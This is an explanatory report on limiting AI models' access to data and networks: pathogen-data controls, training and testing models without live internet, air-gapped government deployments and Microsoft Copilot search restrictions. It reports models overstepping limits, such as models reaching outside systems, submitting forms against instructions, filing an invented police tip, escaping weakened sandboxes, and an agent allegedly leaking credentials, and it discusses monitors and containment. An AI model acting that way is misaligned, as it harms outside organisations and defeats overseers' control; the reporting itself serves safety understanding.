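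Making a working virus takes much more than predicting a sequence. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI model*, Evo 2's developers described laboratory testing as a major challenge, because synthesising long DNA molecules and inserting them into cells is slow and expensive. The filtering experiments show that a determined user can restore a model's predictions despite filtering, but not how much closer this would bring the user to causing harm.

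### Graded access to pathogen data

If fine-tuning is cheap and the data is public, governments could restrict the data itself. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield et al., 2026), published in *Science*, proposes that governments and research funders limit access to a narrow set of pathogen data that carries particular risks when people train AI on it. Almost all other biological data would stay open, and governments would regularly review the restrictions.

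The proposal sorts data into five biosecurity data levels, from 0 to 4. In an interview with Lawfare, its authors said that they drew on laboratories' existing biosafety levels and on genetic privacy rules. They also discussed how hard it is to classify data by what an AI system could learn to do with it instead of by the pathogen it comes from. By that standard, two datasets about the same virus could belong at different levels. Such a scheme cannot recall data that people have already copied. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, emphasised the very large datasets that scientists will produce in the coming years.

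Scientists who design vaccines and track outbreaks are among the people who most need a model that understands dangerous viruses, so they have reason to worry about losing that knowledge. A University of Virginia scientist praised the *Science* proposal but asked, in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), how it would have worked early in the pandemic. Researchers around the world used the virus's published genome to develop tests and vaccines, and a delay of even a few weeks while officials approved requests could have led to many deaths.

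How much scientists lose by working with a filtered model depends on the task. *ViroBench* (2026) compares DNA models with older tools on questions about viruses. DNABERT-S, a model trained on many kinds of virus, was better than BLAST, an older sequence-search program, at placing a virus in the family tree (69.6 against 47.8 in one version of the test). BLAST was better at identifying the virus's host (91.9 against 80.6). A laboratory that only wanted to identify hosts might lose little without the AI model.

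Supporters of restrictions reply that access doesn't have to be all or nothing. Yassif favours several tiers, each with security to match its risk. Rathi and Radford suggested that a developer could give the public a filtered model and let trusted users have the full one. Retraining a filtered model on the missing material would be fairly cheap for the developer. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that filtered models' ability to use facts in the prompt could even be an advantage for a company that runs a model on its own servers. The company could connect the model to a restricted library when a verified scientist is using it and disconnect the library for everyone else.

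These arrangements would help a virologist with an established employer more than a student or a small laboratory in a poor country. They also do little for open-weight models, because anyone can copy the full version once it is public. Vetting users in advance would shorten the delay in an outbreak, but somebody would still have to decide within hours how to classify a new virus.

The proposal is narrow, which makes it easier for scientists to accept but may also make it less effective. In the Princeton experiment, training Evo 2 on related viruses restored its ability with a type of virus that had been excluded from its training data. Governments might therefore also have to restrict data on related viruses, many of which may be harmless and useful to study. Yassif said a key open question is how broad the restrictions need to be.

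## Cutting models off from the live internet during training and testing

Filtering controls the text a model learns from early in training. Later, developers usually use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of these tasks have involved the live web. Each task runs in an environment, the set of files, programs and scoring rules the model works with. If the environment has an open internet connection, the model can read unfiltered pages and act on other people's computers.

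Developers had practical reasons to allow live internet access during training and testing. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains that many of OpenAI's recent models power agents such as Dots, which browse the web and use apps on a person's behalf. These models therefore need practice at browsing. Programming tasks often start with downloading packages, which are ready-made software that the new program depends on. Answering questions about recent events requires pages newer than the training data. Testers also want tests to resemble the conditions in which people will use the model.

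Disconnecting a model from the internet is harder than it sounds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek news report, reports the frustration of an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who wrote in September 2026 that almost every post drew five to ten comments telling the company to just unplug its models. The engineer replied that training needs many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. The following month, OpenAI announced that it was training its most advanced models without live internet access.

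### What replaces the connection

The main substitute for the live internet is a stored copy of part of the web. A developer downloads many pages and indexes them. Software then uses the index to answer the model's searches and returns the saved page when the model opens a link. OpenAI calls its version an "offline world". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company said that models can still learn to browse, search and use applications there. They keep their browsers and coding tools, but can communicate only with authorised agents.

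A stored copy of the web lacks any page that nobody saved, and the saved pages go out of date. A copy of an online shop cannot take an order unless someone builds a working imitation of the shop. But every model sees the same pages, so researchers can compare two models without worrying that a website changed between the tests.

Developers can handle software packages similarly by keeping a local copy of a public package library, often called a mirror. The model installs what it needs from the mirror and never contacts the original site. Staff decide when to update the mirror, so they can check new packages first. If a task needs a package that the mirror lacks, the model cannot do the task as intended.

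These copies keep a model contained only if the network blocks everything else. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security effort, begun in April 2026, that set the company's computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. The company also published stricter practices for cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. By default, these tests should run in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with no internet access. The only outside connection should be to the service that runs the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation.

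According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Anthropic warns in its technical guidance that when a company adds a network destination to an allow-list, the permission covers the whole destination, not just the operation the company has in mind. An agent allowed to read documentation on a code-sharing site, for example, might also be able to post there.

Removing every connection is also difficult. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after July, OpenAI reduced the routes by which its models might reach the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. OpenAI then had teams of its own agents test these services, and they found vulnerabilities in almost all of them. The company patched software and tightened the network further.

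A model working from a saved copy of the web can still read a large part of it, but can't send anything to a stranger's server. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form during an Anthropic test despite instructions to stop before submission. In another test, a model submitted a police tip form containing invented information, and the tip was marked as spam. Neither form would have reached anyone if the models had been using saved copies of those sites.

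### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to isolate during training or testing reached other organisations' computer systems. Both companies paused some of their work, tightened their network controls and resumed in stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's account, both published in August, describe the first pauses.

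| Company | What it stopped or restricted | For how long | What it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | From July, with a separate decision on each kind of work | A limited way of running code first, then other work case by case |
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
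| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until August 28 | The run itself, while some smaller experiments stayed on hold |
| OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | September 20 to October 1 | RL training and internal use, with no live internet during training |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Briefly for internal tests; until some time in August for external ones | Both, under the new practices |
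| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Most RL, while some high-risk environments stayed on hold |
| Anthropic | Live internet access across its internal evaluations | From October, with no end date | Some public tests, in offline form |

The two-week pause is the best-known of OpenAI's measures, but the disruption lasted longer. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, then in development, might have critical cyber capabilities, roughly the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI then required its strictest security for all work on the model. On August 18, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to the new environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research first. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large RL run restarted ten days later.

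The September pause was shorter but covered more. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models after one of them got around the new restrictions. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying its agents had found weaknesses, but no route to the internet that an agent could trivially exploit while hiding from the monitors. This claim is fairly modest because it doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to use or easy to notice.

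Anthropic's restrictions were narrower at first. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on September 1 that the company had resumed most of the paused work. Anthropic then extended its review beyond cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes further cases, some involving US government websites. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than those it had reported earlier, but it still restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations and dropped some public tests.

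Neither company has set a date for lifting these restrictions, which are presumably still in force in December 2026. OpenAI says it will keep training without the internet until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget noted that the company did not describe those safeguards. Anthropic will keep its restrictions until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. In Anthropic's tests, its new detection tools blocked all the reported cases, but they may still miss new ones. Each company will decide for itself when it has met its condition.

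### What the restrictions cost the companies

OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards involved "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not give a total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that experts it interviewed estimated the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the July incident cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate leaves out the engineers' time and the delayed research, which may well have cost more.

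OpenAI's use of its chips gives some indication of the delay. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by about 59% in the week after the August restrictions. The number assigned to other models rose by about 17%, which made up for most of the decline. The two figures imply that Astra-class models had been using at least a fifth of the chips. Since most of the freed chips went to other work, the main loss was progress on the most capable models.

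OpenAI also expanded its use of AI systems to monitor other AI systems. It estimates that the monitors use roughly 20% as much computing as the systems they monitor, though the figure varies widely between kinds of work. This extra computing comes from monitoring, not from disconnection. Monitoring is closer to an alternative to disconnection, since a company with good enough monitors could reconnect its models to the internet, but OpenAI currently does both.

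The network restrictions took staff time at Anthropic. As part of its April security effort, the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers temporarily left model training. Product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work. However, the effort began before the July disclosures and covered much more than internet access, so only part of the staff time went to the network restrictions.

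Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had warned of a much larger burden. According to InfoCom, he argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would essentially mean moving research teams into them, whether in Iowa or elsewhere. OpenAI seems to have avoided this by disconnecting the models' work instead of the whole building. A permanently isolated network, like those some governments use, would be closer to what Adler described.

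Adler also doubted that the safety benefits would justify the burden for a company acting alone. The company would bear all of that burden, while much of the protection would go to the owners of other websites, and its rivals could continue as before. This objection became somewhat weaker in October, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced restrictions within two weeks of each other. But OpenAI's policy covers training and Anthropic's covers internal evaluations, so the two companies have not accepted the same limits.

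### What a model loses without search

The loss of usefulness is easier to measure in a finished model. Google reported in February 2026 that its Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 44% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and about 51% with web search and the ability to run code. Removing both tools lowered its score by about 7 percentage points, or roughly one-seventh.

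Search alone may account for less than that, since running code helps with calculations. The loss also depends heavily on the questions. Many on this exam require reasoning about established knowledge, which a model may have learned in training. Scores would probably fall much more on a test about last week's news, and might hardly fall at all on a test of pure mathematics.

This comparison doesn't show what happens when a developer cuts the connection only during training. A model trained offline can still search the web after release, but it might lack skill at using it, such as handling a page that loads slowly or a site that has changed its layout. A fair test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the live web and the other with stored pages, then compare them on live websites. OpenAI says that live internet access is unnecessary for training and "most evaluation".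 That seems plausible for reading and searching, which a large enough collection of stored pages can imitate well, but less so for tasks that depend on how a website responds.

### What disconnection protects against

The benefit of cutting models off depends partly on how often they would overstep their limits given the chance. In November 2026, Anthropic published Siren, a test in which six Claude models did routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Each scenario included a resource outside the permitted area that would help the model finish. Exame reports that Claude Mythos 5 misused such resources in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. The rates for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series were between 0.6% and 1.6%. Stating the rules explicitly reduced the number of attempts.

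These models ran without the safeguards that come with Anthropic's products, so the rates don't predict how often such behaviour occurs in everyday use. They suggest that newer models need network restrictions less than older ones did. But even a rate of 0.6% would mean 60 cases in 10,000 similar runs, and developers run cybersecurity evaluations many thousands of times. Anthropic warns customers in its documentation not to treat a model's behaviour as a security control.

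OpenAI found an even larger improvement when it tested whether models would try to break into the systems around a difficult task instead of solving it. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests without production safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI published these results on September 1, less than three weeks before the incident that led it to stop training again. A good record in one test is therefore weak grounds for reconnecting a model to the internet. The scale of the problem also calls for caution, as The Tribune reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

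Reading web pages may also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Information Retrieval Induced Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) compared models that had no outside sources with models that could consult Wikipedia or search the open web. As their access widened, the models refused less often and gave more biased and harmful answers. Safety-trained models with retrieval often behaved worse than models that had neither safety training nor retrieval. The decline persisted even when retrieval was accurate and the prompt included instructions meant to prevent it.

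This is an argument against retrieval in general, not specifically against a live connection. A stored copy of the web gives the model much the same text, so OpenAI's offline world might weaken refusals about as much as the real web does. It would also preserve any prompt injections in the saved pages, although staff could scan the pages before the model reads them. To protect refusals, a developer would probably have to let the model read less, which would make it even less useful. The study used models that are now more than a year old, and current models may be more or less susceptible.

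### Whether offline tests are realistic enough

The main objection to offline testing is that the stored web differs from the one people will use the model on. Live sites require logins, change without warning and respond to visitors' actions. A model might do better on a tidy collection of saved pages than it would in practice, or it might fail because a page it needed was missing. Underestimating a model is especially risky in cybersecurity. Human attackers have internet access, so a test without it may make a dangerous model look safe, and the developer may then release it with weaker safeguards.

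Offline tests can also affect how models behave. In some cybersecurity tests, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a connection was open. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models may have interpreted signs of the real internet as consistent with a simulation. The company now recommends instructions such as "You should not access the internet" over claims that the model has no access. An instruction still applies if the sandbox fails to block access, whereas a false claim may lead the model to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

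A model trained entirely on an imitation web might conceivably assume after release that a real website was also an imitation. This is speculative, but developers could check for it by testing the finished model on live sites they own.

Disconnecting an environment without replacing everything its tasks need could encourage the behaviour that the developer wants to prevent. Anthropic warns that when a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for other ways to succeed, which makes them more likely to go beyond what the testers intended. It therefore asks testers to confirm that a task is solvable before they run it.

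In one experiment, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. They then placed it in simulated cybersecurity tests, where another model imitated every tool's responses. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems belonging to others. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. The experiment was about cheating in general, not missing web pages, but it suggests that developers should check their tasks carefully after moving them offline. When Anthropic reviewed its environments in the spring, it flagged more than 10% for problems including cheating, broken tasks and faulty settings.

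A model tested on the live internet may find the answers online, which makes its score a poor measure of its ability. The added realism may also come with harm to outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access in cybersecurity tests, and both took unauthorised actions. OpenAI notes that the agents in the GPT-5.6 Sol test had no explicit instructions about how they could use the connection, and the institute considers this a possible contributing cause.

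Developers could do most of their training and testing offline and save live tests for questions that stored pages cannot answer. Anthropic's practices for cybersecurity tests already allow for live tests when they are needed. If an outside evaluator needs internet access to test an unreleased model, the company will work with them to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run in which the model takes actions it isn't permitted to take.

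## AI on government networks with no internet connection

Governments have kept some networks permanently separate from the internet for decades, while OpenAI and Anthropic cut their models off from it temporarily. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had installed GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on an isolated network for US intelligence agencies. According to Microsoft, the model could read files there but could not learn from them.

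This kind of air gap isolates a whole network, which may have thousands of users, rather than a single computer. A model on the network can't access the web, but it also has no direct way to send documents to anyone outside, so it can be allowed to read documents that no agency would show to an internet-connected model.

### Reading files without learning from them

A model on a classified network can read files through retrieval, which does not change its parameters. The next user therefore cannot extract the files' contents from the model itself, although saved conversations may still contain them.

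People on a classified network do not all have permission to read the same files. For example, one analyst may be allowed to read files about a submarine programme while a colleague is not. Retrieval software can check each person's permissions before it fetches a file. If the agency trained the model on the files instead, the model could answer without fetching them, and the colleague might extract the facts with a well-chosen question.

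An AI system may also be able to read only part of the network it runs on. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes Anthropic's Claude as running on top of existing software in tightly controlled parts of a classified environment. Claude turned large amounts of unstructured information into readable intelligence, but was not connected to weapons or anything else that could act directly on the physical world.

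### Getting a model onto the network

A finished model is a set of files containing its parameters, and it needs software to run. The developer trains it elsewhere and supplies a copy. Staff then check the files and move them onto the isolated network, either on physical media or through a gateway that passes only approved material. They have to repeat this process for each new version.

The company also needs clearance to do the work. Anthropic's vetting for a top secret facility clearance took 18 months, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense. The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025.

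OpenAI describes a closer connection to its deployed models. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Department of Defense, it says that it deploys only through the cloud and runs the safety software itself. A cloud service can run behind an air gap if the provider builds a separate data centre for the classified network, but OpenAI does not explain how its updates would get there.

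### Which models run there in 2026

For some time, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and in February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI agreed to a classified deployment the same day.

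More companies signed agreements in May. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Their agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, the department's labels for environments that hold classified information. *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) adds Oracle, but reports that some of the companies did not yet have formal contracts, so an agreement from May is weak evidence that a company's model is running on these networks.

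The evidence is better for two of them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that people using Maven, a military data system built by Palantir, had tried newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

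It is less clear whether any of these models will train on classified data. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, from deals first signed in 2025. The contracts let developers receive datasets for measuring performance on military tasks, and they refer to expected "iterative refinement" of models for purposes such as intelligence analysis. This could include training on secret documents, or it could mean testing a model on military problems and improving it with other data. If an agency did train a model on secrets, it would presumably have to treat the resulting parameters as secret too, and the developer could not reuse them in a public product.

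### Stale knowledge

A model on an air-gapped network has no information about events after its training except what staff bring in. When an analyst uses it to summarise last night's intercepted messages, everything it needs may already be on the classified network. Assessing an election abroad requires recent news, which somebody must import.

The model also falls behind newer models. Michael said that the leading developer changes every month or even every week, and criticised the Pentagon's earlier reliance on one supplier. He also said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude, though he was defending his department's decision to drop Claude. The switch away from Claude was unfinished after six months, despite a presidential order. Some of the delay probably came from rebuilding the software around the model, which would take time on any network.

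The most striking estimate of lost productivity comes from a system without an air gap. An official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official was comparing Claude with GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified platform, where the official could not build agents or connect the model to an inbox. A classified network could have the same restrictions, but the twelvefold difference is weak evidence of how much disconnection itself reduces productivity.

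### Security updates and the NSA outage

An air gap makes it harder for an outsider to exploit a flaw in a network's software, but the flaw remains. An insider could use it, or someone could unknowingly carry in a file that exploits it. Administrators therefore still need to install security updates, which they have to bring across the gap and test on systems that may be old.

On November 17, 2026, NSANet, the internal network for classified information at the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence for the United States, went down. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that AI had helped uncover two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. On October 21, the NSA and two other agencies had told organisations to patch their systems immediately or take them offline until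 they could. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said some systems had not restarted as expected after patching.

Accounts of the outage's length differ. Two sources told CBS News that the network was running again by the next day, but Freedom Bunker's *Something Is Very Wrong At The NSA* (2026) cites NBC News sources who said it was still down on the third day. The agency told nonessential staff to stay home unless their supervisors wanted them in. Hindustan Times' *NSA outage disrupts US intelligence facility supporting Middle East operations* cites CNN's reporting that staff at a Georgia facility could not use NSANet to reach colleagues in the Middle East. Backup channels and the agency's most sensitive intelligence-gathering systems kept working.

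NSANet is air-gapped, according to a Fox News report that Freedom Bunker cites. The outage therefore shows that a network cut off from the internet can still fail because of a flaw that outsiders found in widely used software. It is not evidence of whether an air gap stops attackers, since officials said there was no sign of an attack.

CNN's sources did not say why the most sensitive systems survived the NSANet outage. Separation may have protected them, since dividing a network can stop a failure from spreading. A former senior official told CNN that NSANet was "more of a network of networks", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *NSA internal network used to share classified information faces an outage*, and thought a complete outage unlikely because of its many redundancies. But the surviving systems may instead have been running different software, or administrators may not have patched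 them yet.

The agency had a similar outage from January 24 to 28, 2000, which effectively stopped the processing of collected data (NSA, 2000). Regional centres that could operate independently took over essential missions. In 2026, by contrast, the Georgia facility also lost NSANet, though its staff had other channels. Analysts who come to depend on an AI model running on such a network would need a fallback for the model as well.

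### Who can see how the model is used

Requests and answers stay on the classified network, where the government and its contractors can log them. The developer knows the model best but normally cannot monitor this traffic as it would on its own servers. This is probably the largest loss of auditability in such a deployment.

Claude Gov is the best-documented case. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot stop anything. The company's limits on military use were purely contractual, and it could not directly see whether the department followed them. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's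 chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in a US airstrike in Iran that killed schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

OpenAI says that its own arrangement lets it do more. The public record for Google and xAI is much thinner.

| Developer | Checks on use | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Gov) | A monitor that scores prompts but cannot intervene | Neither the scores nor, directly, how the department uses the model |
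| OpenAI | Classifiers that the company says it runs and updates, plus staff with security clearances | Enough, the company says, to verify independently that its limits hold |
| Google and xAI | No oversight section in the contract papers released by September 2026 | Not public |

The missing sections for Google and xAI may mean little, because The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on their classified deployments. OpenAI's amended contract has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI may read complete requests, only summaries, or nothing without the department's permission.

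Employees with security clearance are a partial remedy because they can work inside the network and notice problems there. But they usually cannot share classified details with colleagues who lack it, so the company as a whole may learn little. Anthropic reportedly has a similar arrangement despite its dispute with the Pentagon. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* cites a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers work inside the NSA, where they help the agency use Claude Mythos. It is unclear whether the engineers see live operations or whether the model runs behind an air gap.

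Defence officials see developers' control as a danger. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, told Anthropic in February that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. His department then justified labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk partly by claiming that the company had back-door access to deployed models. Anthropic denied this and told an appeals court that it could not manipulate Claude once it was on a classified network (Associated Press, *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*, 2026). By August, the department had backed away from the claim in the California case and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

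The barrier that kept Anthropic from checking how the military used Claude was thus also its best defence against the charge that it could sabotage the military. This defence did not settle the dispute. The California court ruled for Anthropic, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion in September. The vote was 2–1, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026).

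The department has a reasonable case for keeping developers out. A company that could read requests would learn about military operations, and any connection it used would weaken the air gap. Developers can answer that they know how their models fail. Amodei made that argument to Michael in January, saying his proposed limits reflected what the models could do reliably. Separately, hundreds of Google employees warned in April that harmful use of their company's models might occur without their knowledge.

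Giving developers the logs would not satisfy everyone either. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and she prefers independent assessment. On a classified network, assessors would need clearance, access to the logs, and independence from both the developer and the unit using the model.

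The public cannot easily check even the contracts. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a released document with a clause requesting a model with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the company rejected the clause.

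### The contractor's agent on NIPRNet

An air gap also doesn't protect government networks that are connected to the internet. On October 29, 2026, WIRED reported that a contractor from the consulting firm Accenture had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a Pentagon system. According to The Vanguard USA's summary of that report, *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says*, the contractor gave the agent login credentials so that it could write software and set up cloud servers. The agent ran for two months with administrative access. WIRED's unnamed sources said it appeared to have sent the credentials, some passwords and a map of the network to a high-risk website.

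Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* notes that the company did not identify the investigators or say whether it was denying the connection itself. The Pentagon declined to comment.

The system was on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, which is connected to the internet, so even if the report is entirely accurate, it does not describe a failed air gap. The system held sensitive but unclassified information and served several intelligence agencies. The agent needed the internet to work, so an air gap would probably have prevented the incident. The department had already barred its staff from using Claude, but that rule alone was evidently not enough.

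The risk to classified networks is indirect. According to WIRED, developers often test tools on the unclassified NIPRNet before moving them to SIPRNet, for classified information, or JWICS, for top secret material. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, warned that code could behave normally on the unclassified network and do something malicious on a classified one. WIRED found no indication that hackers had entered either classified network. But if an agent writes software that staff later carry across an air gap, the protection the gap provides depends on how well they inspect the software first.

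## Limiting which company files an office assistant can search

Most companies have little use for an air gap because their staff work over the internet. These companies want an AI assistant to search nearly all their documents, leaving out a few such as salary reviews or takeover plans. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and other Microsoft office programs, shows how hard this is to arrange. Microsoft has offered three main ways to limit what Copilot reads, and it acknowledges that two of them can make answers worse.

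### How Copilot finds a file

When a user types a request, Copilot retrieves relevant material from the organisation's emails, chats, calendars and documents, and a language model uses it to write the answer. Microsoft built the search index to match meanings as well as exact words, so a question about redundancies might find a memo that only mentions "headcount". Like the models on classified networks, this model reads the files but is not trained on them.

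The main protection is that Copilot searches with the user's permissions, so according to Microsoft it cannot reach data the user isn't allowed to open. It can still search everything the user is allowed to open, which is far more than a single request needs, so this falls short of least privilege. The protection also depends on the permissions being set correctly.

Employees can often open more company files than they should. Companies keep shared files on SharePoint, a Microsoft service that gives each team or project its own site. *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025), from the administrators' blog Office 365 for IT Pros, attributes this to careless permissions, usually set for whole sites. An earlier Microsoft app, Delve, had already shown people sensitive documents that they could open but had never come across. Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, turned out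 to be even better at finding them.

Microsoft illustrates the problem with an invented company that has a budgeting site. Few employees know about the site, so its owner never set proper permissions. Alex, a marketing specialist, asks Copilot about budgets and gets an answer drawn from the site. He could have opened it all along, but he would have had to know where to look, and Copilot removed that protection.

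Correcting the permissions is the lasting fix, but even a small organisation can have hundreds of sites to check. Microsoft presents its restrictions on whole sites partly as a way to keep Copilot running while administrators do this work.

### The allow-list of sites

The first restriction was an allow-list. Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* explains that an administrator can choose up to 100 sites that Copilot and the organisation's general search will cover. The setting takes effect within an hour. In the invented company, the administrator leaves the budgeting site off the list, and Copilot stops using it to answer Alex's questions.

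The list has wide exceptions. Users can still find files that they created, edited or viewed, files that colleagues shared with them directly, and files from sites they often visit, up to a combined limit of 2,000 recent items. Copilot can also search the user's own emails, chats, calendar and personal storage. If Alex had recently opened a budget file, Copilot could still have used it.

Even so, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Announces Restricted SharePoint Search* (2024) called the 100-site limit "pretty severe", because all but small organisations have far more sites than that. Even the blogger's own small organisation has more than 400. Microsoft concedes that Copilot may give less accurate and less comprehensive answers when it has less to draw on, but does not say how much worse they become. The restriction also makes general search worse for employees who never use Copilot.

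Copilot does show users a notice that an administrator has blocked certain sites and that this limits what Copilot can search. The notice appears whatever the question, so Alex can't tell from it whether the restriction made a particular answer worse.

Microsoft is withdrawing the allow-list. Organisations that weren't already using it have been unable to turn it on since July 31, 2026, and it will stop working for everyone on January 31, 2027. Microsoft will not transfer existing settings to the replacement, and it warns that restricted content may become discoverable if administrators do nothing (Microsoft, 2026). Berry (2026) adds in *Restricted SharePoint Search Retiring Jan. 2027* that the replacement may require extra licences. This should matter less to organisations that pay for Copilot, because their licences include the replacement.

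### Hiding sites from search

The replacement, Restricted Content Discovery, instead lets Copilot search every site the user has permission to open except those that an administrator has hidden. Permissions stay the same, so an employee who knows where a hidden file is can still open it.

This reverses Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to deny access by default, so Copilot can search a site nobody has reviewed until somebody notices the risk. An administrator might overlook the budgeting site, since hardly anyone knew it existed. Microsoft recommends using data access reports to find the sites most at risk, but this helps only as far as the reports identify the right sites.

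Hiding only selected sites leaves Copilot with most of its material. An organisation with 400 sites could hide 20 and leave the other 380 searchable. But Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* warns that overuse leaves search and Copilot with less content and leads to "inaccurate or incomplete results". On a site with more than 500,000 items, the change may also take over a week to reach Copilot, so an administrator who discovers a leak there can't rely on this to stop it quickly.

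Until July 2026, Copilot could still find a file on a hidden site for any employee who had recently viewed, edited or shared it. Microsoft had presented this exception as a convenience, since people need the files they are working on. Microsoft (2026) then announced that it would remove the exception, along with the Copilot buttons on hidden sites. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) welcomed the change and expected no dramatic effect. Employees who work on a hidden site every day are the most likely to notice, because Copilot no longer helps them find their own recent files there.

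Hiding a site does little to hinder audits. The files stay in the underlying index, so lawyers and investigators can still search them with Microsoft's legal discovery tools. The audit log also records when someone turns the setting on or off for a site.

### Labels and the email fault

If only three of a site's files are secret, hiding the whole site restricts more than necessary. A company can instead attach a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", to individual files and emails, then write a data-loss prevention rule that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. Copilot may still list the item among its sources, but it can't use the contents.

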